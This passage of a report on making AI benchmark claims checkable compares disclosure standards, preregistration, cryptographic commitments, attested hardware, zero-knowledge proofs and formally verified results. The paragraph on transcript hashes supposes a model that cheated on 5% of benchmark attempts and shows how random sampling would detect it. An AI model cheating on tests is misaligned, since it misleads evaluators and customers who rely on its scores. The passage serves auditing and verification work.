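The results for each task are especially useful for their size. A pass or a fail is one bit, so all 2,500 attempts fit into about 300 bytes. A reader could use them to rescore model X on OpenAI's 477 tasks, or without the tasks an audit found faulty. If 82 tasks were faulty and model X had solved 30 of them, it would score 370/418, or 88.5%, on the rest. The reader could also compare it with a rival task by task, which tests a small lead much better than comparing two totals.

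### The proposed standards

Researchers and governments have proposed several formats for this information. They differ in how much they require and in which tests they cover:

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Who ran the test, which model, the settings and the exact metric, with optional answers for each task | Public database with more than 200,000 results in May 2026 |
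| Evaluation Cards | 28 fields that combine data on the run with documentation of the benchmark | Public website; work on integration with Hugging Face has begun |
| STREAM | 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge | Voluntary checklist |
| Chaudhury's disclosure standard | Ambiguous wording, incomplete procedures and missing access | Proposal |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results | Voluntary; first public draft, January 2026 |

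The Every Eval Ever database handles conflicting scores well. Different harnesses gave LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, and the database keeps both, along with the settings. Contributors can't alter an accepted record. They can only file a visible correction or retraction, which would prevent silent changes like those in OpenAI's Astra post.

Its main weakness is that most fields are optional. Across the 31 formats it draws results from, an average of 23% of rows include the temperature. Reuel and colleagues also left most fields optional in Evaluation Cards. They argue that people haven't widely filled in long forms, and that a visible gap is more useful than a missing record. They give no grades and set no pass mark. The field for linking to a preregistration, a plan that the tester publishes before the run, was empty in every record they examined.

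STREAM is stricter and fits the labs' own reports better. Its checklist includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the results under alternative conditions and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. It also requires developers to say which result would have proved their conclusion wrong. It has no separate item for contamination, cost or later corrections, so a lab would need to add these before using it for a launch table. Chaudhury designed a standard around the faults found in the audit of 61 public claims, so of the five, it most directly addresses how to check a lab's announcement.

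NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), completed in July, still links to the first draft. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has moved on to other kinds of test. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

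AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) is the clearest sign that governments accept NIST's approach. It lists the network's ten members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It advises evaluators who adjust a prompt or a grading rule between runs to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Such a record amounts to a selection rule plus a history of its changes. But the guidance is for third-party evaluators rather than labs, and it leaves agent tests such as SWE-bench to other documents.

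Labs don't have to follow any of the five standards, and no major lab appears to publish its launch table in any of these formats. Volunteers and software can add a lab's scores to the Every Eval Ever database without the lab's help, so the database's size doesn't show that labs have adopted it.

### When the lab can't show everything

Readers have to take some of the statement about model X on trust because nobody outside the lab can see, for example, how many checkpoints it tried. Before it knows the score, a lab can make such statements more credible by preregistering the checkpoint, the harness, the number of runs and the rule for choosing what to publish. It could still change the plan if the harness broke, but readers would see the change.

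A lab that wants to keep the plan secret until launch can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from a file's contents. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. Before hashing the plan, the lab adds a long random string to it so that outsiders can't find the plan by hashing likely guesses. After launch, the lab publishes the plan and the string, and anyone can check in seconds that they produce the published hash.

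A hash proves that the plan existed on a certain date, but not that the lab followed it. A lab could also publish hashes of 20 plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result, which would bring back the bias of picking the luckiest run. A public register would prevent this if it numbered every hash and counted against the lab any whose plan was never revealed.

Hashes work for other files too. If a lab publishes a hash of the model's weights at launch, an auditor who later gets access to the stored checkpoint can confirm that it is the one the lab tested. The lab can also arrange the hashes of all 2,500 transcripts in a tree with a single hash at the top, and publish only that. It can then show any one transcript and prove that it belonged to the original set. If the model had cheated in 5% of its attempts and the lab had to reveal 60 transcripts picked at random by an evaluator,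 the chance that none of them came from those attempts would be less than 5%.

Attested hardware can give evidence about the run itself. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read. The processor then signs a statement that includes a hash of the program, using a key the manufacturer vouches for. A lab could load its encrypted weights into this area, an evaluator could load encrypted questions, and only the score would come out. This could have helped with Claude Fable 5, which ARC Prize declined to test because Anthropic's terms required retention of users' data.

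The technology is on the market, and the protection usually slows a program down only moderately. The engineering is harder because a flagship model runs on many chips at once, and all of them must be part of the protected system. Both sides also have to inspect the program for leaks and trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection on some earlier processors. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, but gives no results or costs.

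A lab can use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model produced its answers without relying on a trusted chip. The lab publishes a hash or similar commitment to its weights, then computes a proof for each answer that a model with those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning anything about the weights. Researchers have made this work for language models much smaller than today's flagships, but computing the proof takes far longer than running the model. If proving took 1,000 times as much computation, a Terminal-Bench 4.0 run that costs $4,700 would cost $4.7 million. The lab would also have to fix the random numbers used to generate answers in advance. Otherwise, it could generate many answers and prove only the best.

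For now, a lab can use preregistration and hashes with very little extra work. Attested hardware is worth trying where a lab and an evaluator both have information to keep private. Zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation to be practical for the benchmark results published at a model's launch. All these methods show which model a lab tested, but customers would still need evidence that they are getting the same one.

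### Results that carry their own check

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics that it attributed to an internal model. One concerns the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that no algorithm can solve a logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania, OpenAI says its model found a faster algorithm, which would refute the hypothesis. OpenAI put the result on GitHub with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

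If the proof is sound, it doesn't matter which harness the model used or how many times it failed first, and readers don't need access to the model to check it. People still have to check that the proof doesn't assume something it shouldn't and that the formal statement means what the announcement claims, which can be difficult when the statement is about running times. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, are examining the result with Ryan Williams of MIT. They stressed that their involvement doesn't certify the result. Williams said he had signed no confidentiality agreement and would not be paid.

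The physics result is much harder to check because OpenAI has not published all the material. A group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross wants to write its own account first.

A Lean proof also doesn't show how much people helped the model, what the work cost or how many other problems the model failed to solve. A day earlier, AGMAI, an independent panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study, had advised companies to publish formal proofs in repositories they don't control and to explain how they selected the problems. It also advised them not to choose in advance which mathematicians see a result first, but OpenAI did choose them for the computer science and physics results.

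A lab cannot publish a self-contained proof that its model solves 80% of a set of tasks, because the claim is about how often the model succeeds. But anyone can check part of a coding score directly. If a lab publishes the patches its model wrote for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, others can run the tests on them without paying to use the model. This would confirm that 400 patches pass, but not that the model wrote each of them in one attempt.

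### Objections

Publishing transcripts and prompts can leak test items into the training data of later models. This hardly matters for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are already public, but it could ruin a hidden test. ISED recommends withholding a large share of a test set, because developers can use released items to generate similar training data. A lab can still publish the number of questions, the type of answer, the result for each numbered question and one example question, which reveals little of the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry test with held-out data. Scale AI disclosed that DualChem has 600 questions, along with their topics and who reviewed them, and a researcher described a typical question.

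Evaluators can also keep the test data hidden from developers and have them submit their models for testing. NIST launched a programme of this kind in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. It started with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full transcript of a successful cyberattack, for example, could teach someone to repeat it. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developers who have to fix the problem. A lab can also have a third party vouch for what it withholds. Reed and colleagues accepted this when they applied STREAM. The details behind a coding or mathematics score seldom need such protection.

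Labs have a better case for keeping a few details secret. A harness may contain months of work, and competitors could train their own models on a model's private reasoning. A lab can publish the model's actions without the reasoning, and report a score from a public harness alongside the score from its own. Neither concern justifies hiding the reasoning effort, the number of runs or the subset of tasks, because those details would hardly help a rival build a better model.

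Readers can miss important facts in a long report, even when the lab has disclosed them. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time for technical detail, so Evaluation Cards has a summary view for them and a research view for people who want the settings. A lab could similarly publish a short statement, like the one for model X, with a link to a data file. ISED warns that an overly rigid template may encourage labs to game it, which is a reason to leave room for explanations.

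Most of the fields take almost no work to publish. The lab had to choose the model version, benchmark version, subset, prompts, reasoning effort, limits, tools, safeguards, grader and number of attempts before starting the run, so it already has them on file. It also knows where it copied a rival's score from, how it picked the checkpoint and what the run cost. Results for each task and a log of corrections take little more work. Publishing all this also saves other people the expense of rerunning tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning those in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the agent tests.

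Repeated runs, contamination checks and transcript review are the expensive fields to fill in. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and a good contamination check may require people to write new tasks. Reading all 2,500 of model X's transcripts at five minutes each would take more than 200 hours, while reading a random sample of 60 would take five hours.
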